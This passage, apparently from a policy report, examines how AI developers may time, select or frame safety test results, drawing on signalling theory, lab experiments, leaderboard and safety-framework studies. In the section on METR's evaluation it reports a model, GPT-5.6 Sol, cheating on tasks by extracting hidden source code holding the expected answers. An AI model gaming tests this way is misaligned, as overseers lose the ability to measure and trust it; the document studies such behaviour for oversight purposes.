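The probability that an unrefuted alarm is true is about 0.53 after one week and 0.74 after ten. The size of this increase depends on how well outsiders can check the alarm. If only the developer has access to the model and scrutiny refutes just 1% of false alarms a week, the probability after ten weeks is still only about 0.53.

The calculation treats the date as fixed, but a developer with a false alarm would like to release it late. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2018), in *When to Drop a Bombshell*, study a sender, either good or bad, who wants to look good at a deadline. She may at some point receive something to release, and releasing it starts a public flow of information about whether she is good or bad. Early release exposes her to more scrutiny, but it also makes her look credible because a bad sender fears scrutiny more. In equilibrium, bad senders release later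 than good ones.

To extend the example, suppose half of developers find their alarm ten weeks before the vote and half find it one week before, regardless of whether the alarm is true. Each developer knows whether its alarm is true and wants the public to believe it at the time of the vote. In equilibrium, developers that find a true alarm early release it at once, while about 88% of those that find a false one early wait until the last week.

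| Unrefuted alarm at the time of the vote | Probability that it is true if developers release at once | Probability that it is true if developers choose the date |
|---|---|---|
| Released ten weeks before | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Released one week before | 0.53 | 0.37 |

A few false alarms still come out early, because if every developer with a false alarm waited, the public would be certain that an early alarm was true. Announcing a false alarm early would then be worth the risk, even with only a 35% chance that it would survive ten weeks of scrutiny.

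A last-minute alarm is now less credible than it would have been if nobody had checked anything, because the public knows that false alarms are concentrated just before the vote. This hurts a developer that really did discover a danger a week before the vote, and a regulator that dismissed every late warning would dismiss some true ones. The developer could protect itself by proving when it made the discovery, for example with test records dated by an outside body. The probability for alarms found in the last week would then return to 0.53.

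Gratton and colleagues find support for their predictions in the timing of US presidential scandals and initial public offerings. Whether the pattern holds for AI depends partly on what a developer loses when scrutiny refutes its claims. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2016, senders delay and sometimes never release what they have, so their silence before a deadline doesn't prove they had nothing to announce.

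A sender can also benefit from disclosing information later. In *Not Only What but Also When*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) consider a manager who may learn several facts about a company over two periods and wants a high share price in both. Investors don't know how many facts the manager has learned. They interpret a later disclosure more favourably than an earlier one, even though when the manager learns a fact is unrelated to the company's value.

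The two models disagree because the date matters for a different reason in each. In the first, an earlier announcement gives outsiders more time to refute a claim. In the second, the date affects what investors infer about other facts the manager may be withholding. A regulator reading a timed announcement should therefore ask whether outsiders could have refuted it with more time. If not, late publication alone is little reason to suspect the developer, and it is more useful to ask which other results the developer has.

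### What theory suggests a regulator should ask for

Registering tests beforehand deals with several of these problems. A developer that has to submit a list of planned tests, with their set-ups and dates, can't secretly run extra ones or present an old result as new. But registration makes testing visible, which creates the danger that Herresthal describes. A developer may register fewer tests, or avoid the ones most likely to produce awkward evidence. A regulator could respond by requiring a minimum amount of testing, so that developers can't stop early.

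Disclosing the number of attempts is a smaller demand. In the example where developers ran either one test or twenty, this disclosure would cut the average variance of the error from 1.51 to 0.64. Developers would probably argue about what counts as an attempt, since a trial run abandoned halfway can still show which set-up will give the preferred score. The same difficulty arises when developers privately test AI models for public leaderboards, which a later section covers.

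A developer won't necessarily volunteer how many tests it ran. It might if it was wasting money on tests that its audience corrected for anyway. But Li and Zhu show that when the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed, the sender does equally well whether it announces its method or hides it. A developer in that position has no reason to disclose the number if doing so has even a small downside, so the regulator would have to require it.

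The regulator can also run its own tests and time them based on the developer's reports. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) models a decision-maker who relies on an agent's reports but can also test. If she decides whether to test again based only on whether the agent reported anything, the agent keeps an advantage. She removes it by also considering whether the first report was good or bad news for him. Among policies that lead to the same final decisions, this is the cheapest one that makes the agent disclose everything he learns.

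Critics can partly offset a developer's selective testing. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a model of a trial in which the jury naively treats the evidence as a random sample. If both sides produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information. Outside critics could provide this balance only if their access to the AI model were similar to the developer's and they could afford to test it.

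Finally, a regulator can design a test on the assumption that developers will cheat. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) analyses tests in which an agent seeking approval can secretly falsify what is tested, at a cost. Suppose a regulator wants to approve models whose true safety score is at least 60, and developers find it worthwhile to add up to 10 points. A pass mark of 60 would let through models with true scores as low as 50, so the regulator could raise it to 70. Only models that deserve approval could then pass, although developers of models between 60 and 70 would have to falsify their scores to do so. The best tests in the paper combine a stricter standard with a small chance of approval for agents who fall short, which gives them less to gain from falsifying. Such a rule would be awkward to defend in public, because it makes some developers of safe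 models cheat and occasionally approves a model that the regulator knows is below its standard.

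## Controlled experiments on senders and audiences

Models of signal jamming predict that senders distort a result even when this gains them nothing on average, and that audiences work out the distortion and subtract it. Company records are poor evidence on either point, because researchers seldom know what employers or investors believed when they read a result. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the sender's reward, record the hidden action and ask the audience what it believes.

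### Hidden effort in the laboratory

*Career concerns incentives* (Koch, Morgenstern and Raab, 2009) reports an experiment that tested Holmström's model on 84 students in Bonn and London. The students played 12 rounds in groups of three managers and four employers. In every round, the computer gave each manager a random ability from 0 to 19, which she couldn't see. She then chose an effort from 0 to 19, and each extra point of effort cost her more than the last. An employer who hired her earned her ability minus her wage, and so gained nothing from her effort. The instructions used neutral words, such as "base value" for ability. Students earned about €10 in Bonn and £10 in London.

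In half of the groups, employers saw only the total of ability and effort before offering wages. In the other half, they also saw ability, so effort could not change their beliefs about it, and the model predicts no effort.

When ability is hidden, the total contains no noise, so employers who expect a certain effort should give the total a weight of 1. Managers should then add effort until another point costs more than 1. The twelfth point costs 0.91 and the thirteenth costs 1.10, so the predicted effort is 12. Lower efforts can also be equilibria if employers react oddly to totals they didn't expect. Suppose employers expect an effort of 2, so no total should exceed 21. If they would infer from a total of 22 that the manager's ability was only 7, managers would have little reason to try harder.

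| | Employers see only the total | Employers also see ability |
|---|---|---|
| Effort the model predicts | 12, or less in some equilibria | 0 |
| Average effort | 6.96 | 4.17 |
| Share of choices with no effort | 17% | 40% |
| Rise in wage offers per point of ability | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Rise in wage offers per point of effort | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Managers put in 2.8 points more effort when their ability was hidden. The gap is unlikely to be chance, and managers with hidden ability worked harder in all 12 rounds. But managers whose ability was visible also spent money on effort that could not help them. Koch and colleagues attribute this to mistakes that cost managers too little for them to notice. A manager who wasted effort in a round still made an average profit of 8.31, whereas an employer that bid more than the ability on its screen lost an average of 16.39, and employers soon stopped overbidding.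 Anyone who had studied only the groups with hidden ability would have attributed all 7 points of effort to signal jamming, more than twice the 2.8 points that hiding ability added.

### How well the employers corrected

After the eighth round, the employers who saw only totals wrote down the ability they would expect a manager to have for each possible total from 0 to 38. On average, their answers were close to the managers' true abilities. They discounted high totals more than low ones instead of subtracting a fixed amount from each, and their wage offers rose by only about 0.4 for each extra point in the total.

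Employers had good reason for most of the gap between 0.4 and the predicted 1. Half of them said afterwards, correctly, that managers had chosen very different efforts. The standard deviation of effort was 4.89, so its variance was about 24, while the variance of ability was about 33. The best fixed weight on the total was therefore 33/(33 + 24), or 0.58. The employers faced much the same difficulty as an audience that doesn't know a developer's reward. Carelessness probably explains part of the rest, since offers also rose too slowly when employers could see ability directly.

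The managers' incentives depended on these real employers, not the ideal ones in the model. The two best offers a manager received rose by about 0.47 for each extra point of effort. The fifth point of effort cost 0.46 and the sixth cost 0.53, so her most profitable choice was 5. Koch and colleagues reach the same figure from the wage offers themselves. The managers' effort of 6.96 was slightly higher than the offers justified, although the extra effort cost them little.

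Employers' beliefs were accurate on average, but employers still made losses. A manager could take the best of four offers, and the best offer tended to come from the employer that overrated her most, a problem economists call the winner's curse. In the first six rounds, 77% of the offers that managers accepted lost money for the employer, compared with 36% in the last six. Two employers in these groups went bankrupt after making about half of their offers at wages higher than any manager could have been worth.

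Overbidding also seems to have spared the managers the loss of earnings that Holmström's model predicts when ability is hidden. They earned 10.77 a round when it was hidden and 9.89 when it was visible, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The winner's curse matters more for a developer's investors than for its regulator. A developer raising money can, like the manager, deal with whichever investor believes its test scores most. Even if most investors correct for inflated scores, the price could still reflect the views of those who don't. A regulator doesn't compete with anyone for the right to decide, so the experiment gives less reason to expect this error from it.

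### When the audience wants the effort

An earlier experiment produced the opposite result. In *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market*, Irlenbusch and Sliwka (2003) gave 112 students in Erfurt a game with the same effort costs and range of abilities. The students also played in groups of three managers and four employers for 12 rounds, and earned 0.1 German marks per unit of the game's currency. But each round had two periods. Employers offered wages before each period, managers chose an effort in each, and the employer earned the sum of the manager's ability and effort.

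A selfish manager should make no effort in the second period, when she gains nothing from it. In the first period, she should choose an effort of 12 if employers will see only her output and 0 if they will also see her ability. But managers' first-period effort averaged 3.54 when ability was hidden and 5.60 when employers would see it. Koch and colleagues quote similar figures, 3.56 and 5.50, from the journal version, Irlenbusch and Sliwka (2006).

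Some people repay a generous wage with hard work even when they gain nothing by it, and an employer in this game would want to hire one of them for the second period. A manager whose effort is visible can show that she is such a person, or pretend to be. When employers could see ability, their second-period offers rose by 0.32 for each point of first-period effort, although a selfish manager would not have repeated the effort.

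| | Koch and colleagues | Irlenbusch and Sliwka |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a point of effort to the employer | 0 | 1 |
| Average effort, ability hidden | 6.96 | 3.54 (first period) |
| Average effort, ability visible | 4.17 | 5.60 (first period) |
| Rise in wage per point of the total, ability hidden | About 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Rise in wage per point of effort, ability visible | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Irlenbusch and Sliwka concluded that showing a willingness to work is a more natural motive than trying to look able. Koch and colleagues replied that the predicted effect of hiding ability appears in their own design, which removes the first motive. The reply is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't fully explain why managers with hidden ability worked so much less in Erfurt, where they had both motives. Koch and colleagues suggest that the Erfurt students may have settled on one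 of the low-effort equilibria. The Erfurt result is also statistically weaker, since it comes from 13 groups and is significant only at the 10% level.

The two experiments together suggest that the effect of inspecting a developer depends on what the inspector would see. Effort that only moves a score is like effort in the first game, and a developer would probably do less of it if a regulator could watch. A thorough search for dangerous abilities is more like effort in the second game, because the regulator values the search itself. Making the search visible would let a developer earn a reputation for thoroughness, so a log of test set-ups might reduce efforts to move the score and increase searching. This is an inference from experiments in which students chose numbers, but it fits the earlier example of a developer that searches briefly because nobody gives it credit for searching longer.

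### How long strategic play takes to develop

Managers and employers in these games needed practice, and experiments on entry deterrence show in more detail how players learn. These experiments use Milgrom and Roberts's model of an incumbent with hidden costs, so they test costly signalling through a visible act rather than a hidden one. *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, the experiment in which entrants mistakenly stayed out of the market, is closer to Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

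Cooper and Kagel (2001), in *The Impact of Meaningful Context on Strategic Play in Signaling Games*, ran sessions of 12 to 16 people, usually lasting 36 games. The incumbent had high or low costs with equal probability and chose an output from 1 to 7. The entrant saw the output and decided whether to enter, which was worthwhile only against a high-cost incumbent. Staying out earned the entrant 25 US cents. Entering without learning anything from the output would earn 35 cents on average in one version and about 19 cents in another. Players changed roles every six games.

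An incumbent that ignored the entrant would produce 2 if its costs were high and 4 if they were low. Most equilibria require the incumbent to act more strategically. A high-cost incumbent may produce 4 to pass for a low-cost one (pooling), or a low-cost incumbent may produce 6, an output that a high-cost incumbent would never gain by choosing (separation).

In *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997) found that incumbents began by choosing output without regard to the entrant, then tried to pool, and separated only if pooling could not last. Their learning model explains this order. Entrants notice that an output of 2 comes from high-cost incumbents and enter more often when they see it, so high-cost incumbents move to 4. If entering without knowing the incumbent's costs has a higher expected payoff than staying out, entrants start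 to enter at 4 as well. Low-cost incumbents move up to an output that high-cost incumbents won't copy only after this happens. Players reach the equilibrium by reacting to what has already happened, without needing to work it out beforehand.

Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997), in *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, found that strategic play developed faster when entrants could more easily see that a high-cost incumbent would never choose an output of 6 or 7. In one version of the game, these outputs would lose money for a high-cost incumbent. In another, they would earn a little, but less than other outputs would, whatever the entrant did. The theory makes the same prediction for both versions, and high-cost incumbents never chose these outputs in either. A costly precaution may likewise fail to reassure a regulator that can't easily work out what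 the precaution would have cost a less careful developer.

Wording also affected how soon high-cost incumbents tried to pass for low-cost ones. In sessions where Cooper and Kagel called the players an "existing firm" and an "other firm" instead of A and B, these incumbents did so more often in the early games, but the difference faded as players gained experience. Psychologists had already seen larger effects of this kind. In one logic puzzle, about 10% of people choose the right cards to check a rule about letters and numbers, but about 70% do when the rule is about under-age drinking.

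Incumbents in these games chose honest outputs at first because they had not yet seen entrants react. Developers might similarly report scores on a new evaluation honestly until they learn which scores bring delays or new customers. If so, several years of honest scores from a test that nobody acted on would be weak evidence about the scores developers will publish once decisions depend on the test.

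### Reading too little into silence

A developer can also leave a result out, and the audience must then interpret the silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied this in a game where the sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can show it or say nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver earns more when their guess of the number is more accurate, and the sender earns more when the guess is higher.

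In theory, a sender can hide almost nothing by staying silent. A sender with a 5 will show it, so silence means 4 or less. A sender with a 4 will then want to show it too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, so only a sender with a 1 has no reason to reveal the number. A receiver who follows this reasoning will treat silence as a 1.

Senders in the experiment showed high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers guessed too high when they saw no number, so hiding low numbers benefited the senders. For example, if senders hide every 1 and 2, the hidden numbers average 1.5, but a receiver who treats silence as uninformative will guess 3. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, which suggests that they hid low numbers because they expected receivers to guess too high.

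Repeated feedback reduced the error. Receivers became more sceptical when they learned the sender's number after each round. The employers in Koch's experiment also improved after seeing the true ability of the managers they hired, and the losses may have helped.

A developer that publishes results for some dangers and not for others relies on the same kind of reader. Its silence is harder to interpret than silence in the game, because it may never have run the test. That possibility makes it somewhat easier to hide bad results, but it also means that assuming the worst whenever a result is missing would be unfair to a developer with nothing to hide.

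### A field trial with pollution auditors

In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the senders were professional auditors and the audience was a real regulator. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 of these plants. The researchers changed the rules for about half of them, chosen at random.

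The trial assigned auditors to this half at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated a sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. A regulator could not have corrected these reports by adding a fixed amount, because a plant slightly above the limit and one far above it could both be reported as just below it.

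Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then reduced their emissions modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations. A plant has more reason to pollute less when it can no longer count on a favourable reading.

The trial is strong evidence that senders respond to who chooses them, who pays them and who checks their work. It does not show which of these mattered most, since the new rules changed all three at once. It also provides little evidence on whether officials can detect bad reports, because the improvement came from better reports rather than a more sceptical audience.

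A regulator could try the same arrangement with the outside evaluators that AI developers hire. The repeat measurement would probably be the hardest part to copy. A second technician can measure the same chimney, although emissions vary from day to day. When a second evaluator repeats a test on an AI model, a matching result proves very little if both evaluators missed an ability because they used a poor set-up.

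### What students can't tell us about regulators

None of these experiments involved AI companies or the officials who oversee them, and the differences could matter in either direction. Students have about an hour to learn an unfamiliar game, and a mistake costs them cents. A regulator has specialist staff and legal powers, and it can ask a developer why a score looks odd instead of guessing. Cooper and Kagel's result suggests that people start to think strategically sooner when they recognise a situation, which should favour officials who know the industry.

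Officials also have motives that the games leave out. An employer in Koch's experiment wanted only to estimate ability correctly. A regulator may fear the blame for approving a dangerous model more than the harm from delaying a safe one, or a government may press it to help local firms. It could interpret a score correctly and still make a decision that looks naive or overcautious to outsiders.

Developers also differ from students. The stakes in the laboratory were small and everybody knew them, so the results provide little evidence of how hard a company would try to distort a test when a funding round depends on it. A company can also hire people to search for distortions that no experimenter thought to include among the options.

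Participants in these experiments got more feedback than a regulator probably would. Over six rounds, an employer in Koch's experiment saw 18 totals, and it learned a manager's true ability within minutes of hiring her. Entrants in Cooper and Kagel's games could also see the incumbents' true costs in every other pair's game. A regulator that assessed three models a year would need six years to see 18 cases, and it might never learn the truth about some of them.

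## Studies of what AI developers publish about their tests

Researchers can compare what AI developers publish with what those developers tested or promised earlier, even without knowing how dangerous a model was. These studies cover many models or companies, so they are better evidence of general practice than any single launch. They rarely show why a developer left something out.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

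Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a rating for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena had an unannounced policy that let a few providers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best version's rating. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before the release of Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also tested heavily in private.

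Luck affects every rating, so the highest of many tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues confirmed, with simulations and by entering private versions of their own, that choosing the best version inflates its rating. Readers could have allowed for this if they had known about it, but they couldn't tell whether a provider had picked a rating from many or got it on the first attempt.

Each contest also gives the provider a real user's question. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, by the study's estimate, while 83 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) shared about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set drawn from Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

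Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has ordinary uses, which are to show developers which version people prefer and to keep an unreleased model anonymous. The versions probably differed in quality, so part of the best one's lead would be real. Arena's policies may have grown out of a series of concessions to large providers, without anyone planning the result. Most of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes with these providers and had complained that Arena showed its model to users too rarely. According to 404 Media, Arena accepted some of the criticisms but disputed some of the numbers and the paper's description of how the site ranks models.

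Arena's ratings measure how much people like a model's answers, so the study shows how selection works but not that anyone distorted a finding about danger. Selection would be harder to catch in danger tests, because many of them happen entirely inside the company. Researchers could count the private versions on Arena because those versions appeared to the public under false names.

### Changes to safety frameworks that announcements leave out

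Whether a model is below a danger threshold depends on where the developer sets the threshold. If a developer raises its threshold from 40 solved tasks to 50, a model that solves 45 falls below it without becoming any safer. Developers set these thresholds in public safety frameworks, where they also promise to run particular tests. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers change such promises without telling readers.

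The study traces 710 commitments by twelve developers across twelve pairs of successive framework versions. For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the 392 material changes, the reader would not. This includes changes that the account mentioned only in general terms, for instance by noting that procedural commitments had changed. For 30% of the changes, the account gave no hint.

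| Change to a commitment | Number of changes | Share that the developer's account did not identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% |
| Newly added | 151 | 62% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% |

One Google DeepMind threshold for models that speed up AI research originally included a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. A later version compared progress only with "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels.

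Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. That figure may overstate how much laxer frameworks are becoming, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. The finding that weakenings were less visible than strengthenings looks more reliable. It held in seven of the eight pairs, although the margin was sometimes tiny.

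Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Changelog writers may describe a revision theme by theme, as they remember making it, or may want to publicise the tools they introduced. A company may also loosen a promise because it proved impractical. The coding also has weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did much of it, although Anthropic is one of the twelve developers, and only Zhu checked the results by hand. The models often disagreed about whether an account identified a change fully or only in general terms. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the 64% to 49%.

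Anyone can compare two published versions of a framework, so these revisions are not strictly hidden actions. But few readers will make the comparison, and a marked-up copy showing every edit would spare them from having to. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. California requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. A developer can satisfy both with general statements, so Zhu proposes also requiring it to list each changed commitment and the direction of the change.

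### Tests with and without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. Testing a model without these safeguards measures what it could do for someone who got around them or stole the model, while testing it with them measures what a user of the released product could get it to do. The table gives invented scores on a test of 100 network attacks, with the conclusions that *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) draws from each combination of scores.

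| Model | Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with strong safeguards | 6 | 1 | Probably safe to release, even as a download |
| Weak, with weak safeguards | 6 | 6 | May be safe, but a stronger successor would need better safeguards |
| Capable, with strong safeguards | 60 | 6 | May be safe on the developer's own servers, but not as a download |
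| Capable, with weak safeguards | 60 | 55 | Not safe to release without better safeguards |

A regulator that sees only a score of 6 with safeguards can't tell whether the model is weak or well guarded. If it takes 6 as the model's ability, it may badly underestimate what a thief could do with it. A regulator that sees only a score of 60 without safeguards can't tell whether the safeguards work, and may overestimate the danger from ordinary users. So a developer can publish the score with safeguards to reassure, or the score without them to alarm, and doesn't have to falsify either. Knowing the developer's motive doesn't help the regulator much, because the gap between the two scores ranges from 0 to 54 in the table, which leaves no typical gap to add or subtract.

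Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six large developers had reported by early 2025 and found that few had covered tests of their models both with safeguards and in versions that seldom refused requests. OpenAI compared the two in detail for its o1 model. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards, while Anthropic tested Claude 3 and 3.5 only in versions that seldom refused. Meta published one sentence about weapons tests on Llama 3.1 and did not say which version it had tested. In a separate study of hacking, Meta described models as running "without guardrails", but they still refused some requests. DeepSeek gave no details of either kind of test, and Alibaba reported only a brief check of how often its model complied with harmful requests.

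Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so a version without safeguards may have to be built separately. Publishing detailed results could help attackers. Developers also have good reason to test the version that customers will use. The review covers only a few companies, and their practices may have changed since.

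### One set of runs, three results

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. This was unusually hard for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

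| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, its ranking would be very different.

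Counting cheating as failure makes sense because exploiting a flaw in a test isn't the same as doing the task. But it understates a model's ability if the model could have solved the task without cheating. Discarding the runs avoids rewarding cheating or understating ability, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR published its scoring rule and all three estimates, so a reader who disagrees with the rule can use another estimate. If a developer instead ran the same test privately and, after seeing all three results, published only one as the model's time horizon, outsiders wouldn't know whether the scoring rule had made it too high or too low. The error could be far larger than any ordinary correction for bias.

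Even when testers report openly, they can count only the cheating they detect. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so a tester could shift the result before scoring began. METR relied on the general trend in AI and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI also reviewed the post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

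### Who chooses the questions

A developer could also influence which questions go into a test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a company that can spend effort to give more weight to the questions its AI answers well. The company has more reason to do this when more depends on the score and when the test's designers are easier to influence. Choosing which questions to include is the extreme case, in which each question gets either full weight or none.

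Suppose a model solves 60% of questions about finding security flaws and 20% of questions about exploiting them. It scores 40% if the two topics count equally, 48% if finding flaws counts for 70% of the test, and 32% if finding flaws counts for 30%. Every run is genuine, and the developer could publish all of them. Esposito and Zhang are concerned with companies that want high scores, but a developer that wanted to look safe could choose weights that lower its score.

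In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best AI models can do. A danger test made up of questions far beyond every current model would therefore produce reassuring scores and reveal very little.

Publishing a test's questions would expose a slanted selection, but it would also let developers train their models on those questions. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing the designers' procedures, qualifications and checks for leaks. Their model doesn't test this advice, because they built it on the assumption that open procedures make a test better. The paper's data cover experts' pay for evaluation work, so they provide no evidence of companies influencing a test.

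Keeping test questions secret can also make scores a worse guide to how well a model serves customers. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated six AI developers competing for customers and investment over 40 rounds, guided partly by their scores on 13 benchmarks. They measured the gap between each published score and how well the model served the customers who cared about those skills. Switching from public to secret questions narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. On a medical benchmark, for instance, the secret questions depended less on knowledge and more on general reasoning, which the developers had worked harder to improve, so scores rose but customers were no better off.

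This result comes from ten runs of each condition in which language models made the companies' decisions. Dave and colleagues also did 50 runs with fixed rules and, as a check, three with each of two other language models. These numbers are small, but the same three benchmarks got worse in all ten of the main runs, so chance is a smaller worry than the researchers' assumptions about how secret questions differ from public ones and which benchmarks exist at the start. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap on the medical benchmark never widened when the opening set included a test of specialist knowledge. The simulation also leaves out developers' internal danger tests. It gives a regulator a reason to check that a secret test measures the same abilities as the public one, but it doesn't show how often real tests would fail that check.

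### What the proposed reporting rules would reveal

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments will neglect some risks if they demand strong evidence before they regulate, partly because companies choose what to disclose. They want the first rules to help outsiders find and study risks. Several proposals would do this, but they differ in how much they would reveal about tests a developer has kept to itself.

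Bowen and colleagues want developers to give approved government bodies the test results from before and after adding safeguards. A regulator could then work out which row of the earlier table a model belongs in. It still wouldn't know how many set-ups the developer had tried, or how hard its testers had looked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, builds on earlier recommendations that developers register their analysis beforehand and state their prompting methods and computing budgets. A regulator could tell from a stated budget whether a search that found nothing had been brief.

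*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a system that collects published test results and rates how fully developers document them. A fully documented test can still be a poor one, and *Evaluation Cards* warns that companies may present a high rating as proof of good testing. The system also covers only published results, so a developer could get a high rating for the tests it chose to report.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should make authors list every claim that a model is safe enough, along with the materials outsiders would need to check it. If publishing the materials would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors could inspect them. If even that were impossible, a paper could mention the result but not use it to argue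 that a model is below a danger threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues believe that the claims with the greatest consequences are now often the hardest to check. Red-team summaries, for example, almost never include the test procedure or the reasons for the threshold.

Repeating a test can expose a lucky score but not a weak set-up. Unpublished tests would also stay hidden unless authors had to list them. The rule would cover only conference papers, whereas developers report many of their findings about danger in system cards.

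Controlled disclosure, in which a developer shows sensitive material only to selected outsiders, addresses unpublished tests more directly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of disclosure. At the lowest, the developer tells evaluators about its internal tests, including any conflicting results and the methods it used to draw out the model's abilities. At the highest, it gives them full reports and red-teaming transcripts. The lowest level is close to cheap talk if evaluators can't check what they are told, while complete transcripts would let them count the attempts.

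*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for the models that developers use in their own research. Developers would publish summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner, which would leave them less room to time their announcements.

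Outside evaluators also need the freedom to publish what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information with METR for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. This gave METR more independence than it had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Developers may be less willing to volunteer for more detailed reports, which take more work and could expose secrets. A government could make access compulsory, but a developer that expects the regulator to see every test may then stop testing early, as in Herresthal's model.

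## Cases of AI developers' precautions and announcements, 2019 to 2026

A developer may take a precaution because it fears what its model might do (a sincere motive) or for the effect on people watching (a strategic one), and real companies can have both motives at once. A single launch can sometimes reveal why a developer acted as it did, as long as the two motives would have led to different behavior.

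### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text. According to Fortune (2025), the company withheld the full model and its source code, saying it feared misuse, but let selected news outlets try a demonstration version. Many academics thought the danger was overblown, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released part of the model, then the full model some months after the announcement.

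The public saw the stated reason, the demonstration and the eventual release. It couldn't see what OpenAI's staff expected people to do with the model, or how much they wanted the headlines. A sincere developer that was unsure of the danger, and so released a little, watched for misuse and then released the rest, would leave the same public record as a strategic developer that held the model back while it attracted attention and released it afterwards.

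Critics often cite what happened after OpenAI eventually released GPT-2. *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column by Parmy Olson in The Straits Times, recalled that the only result was more curiosity about the company. This suggests that the fear was exaggerated, but it would count against OpenAI's sincerity only if the company had known that in 2019. The choice of journalists as the first users is slightly better evidence of insincerity, since a strategic developer would certainly want them. But a company worried about machine-written propaganda might also want reporters to see it.

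Private arguments are more informative because they attract no publicity. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) describes years of office politics at OpenAI between a safety faction and a business faction. Dario Amodei, who led the safety faction and now runs Anthropic, constantly insisted that their work was too dangerous to release. Page Hedley, the company's policy adviser at the time, recalled that OpenAI's president responded to a plan for avoiding an arms race by asking how to raise more money and win. If both accounts are right, some people at OpenAI sincerely feared its models while others were focused on the competition, and a single announcement could serve both groups.

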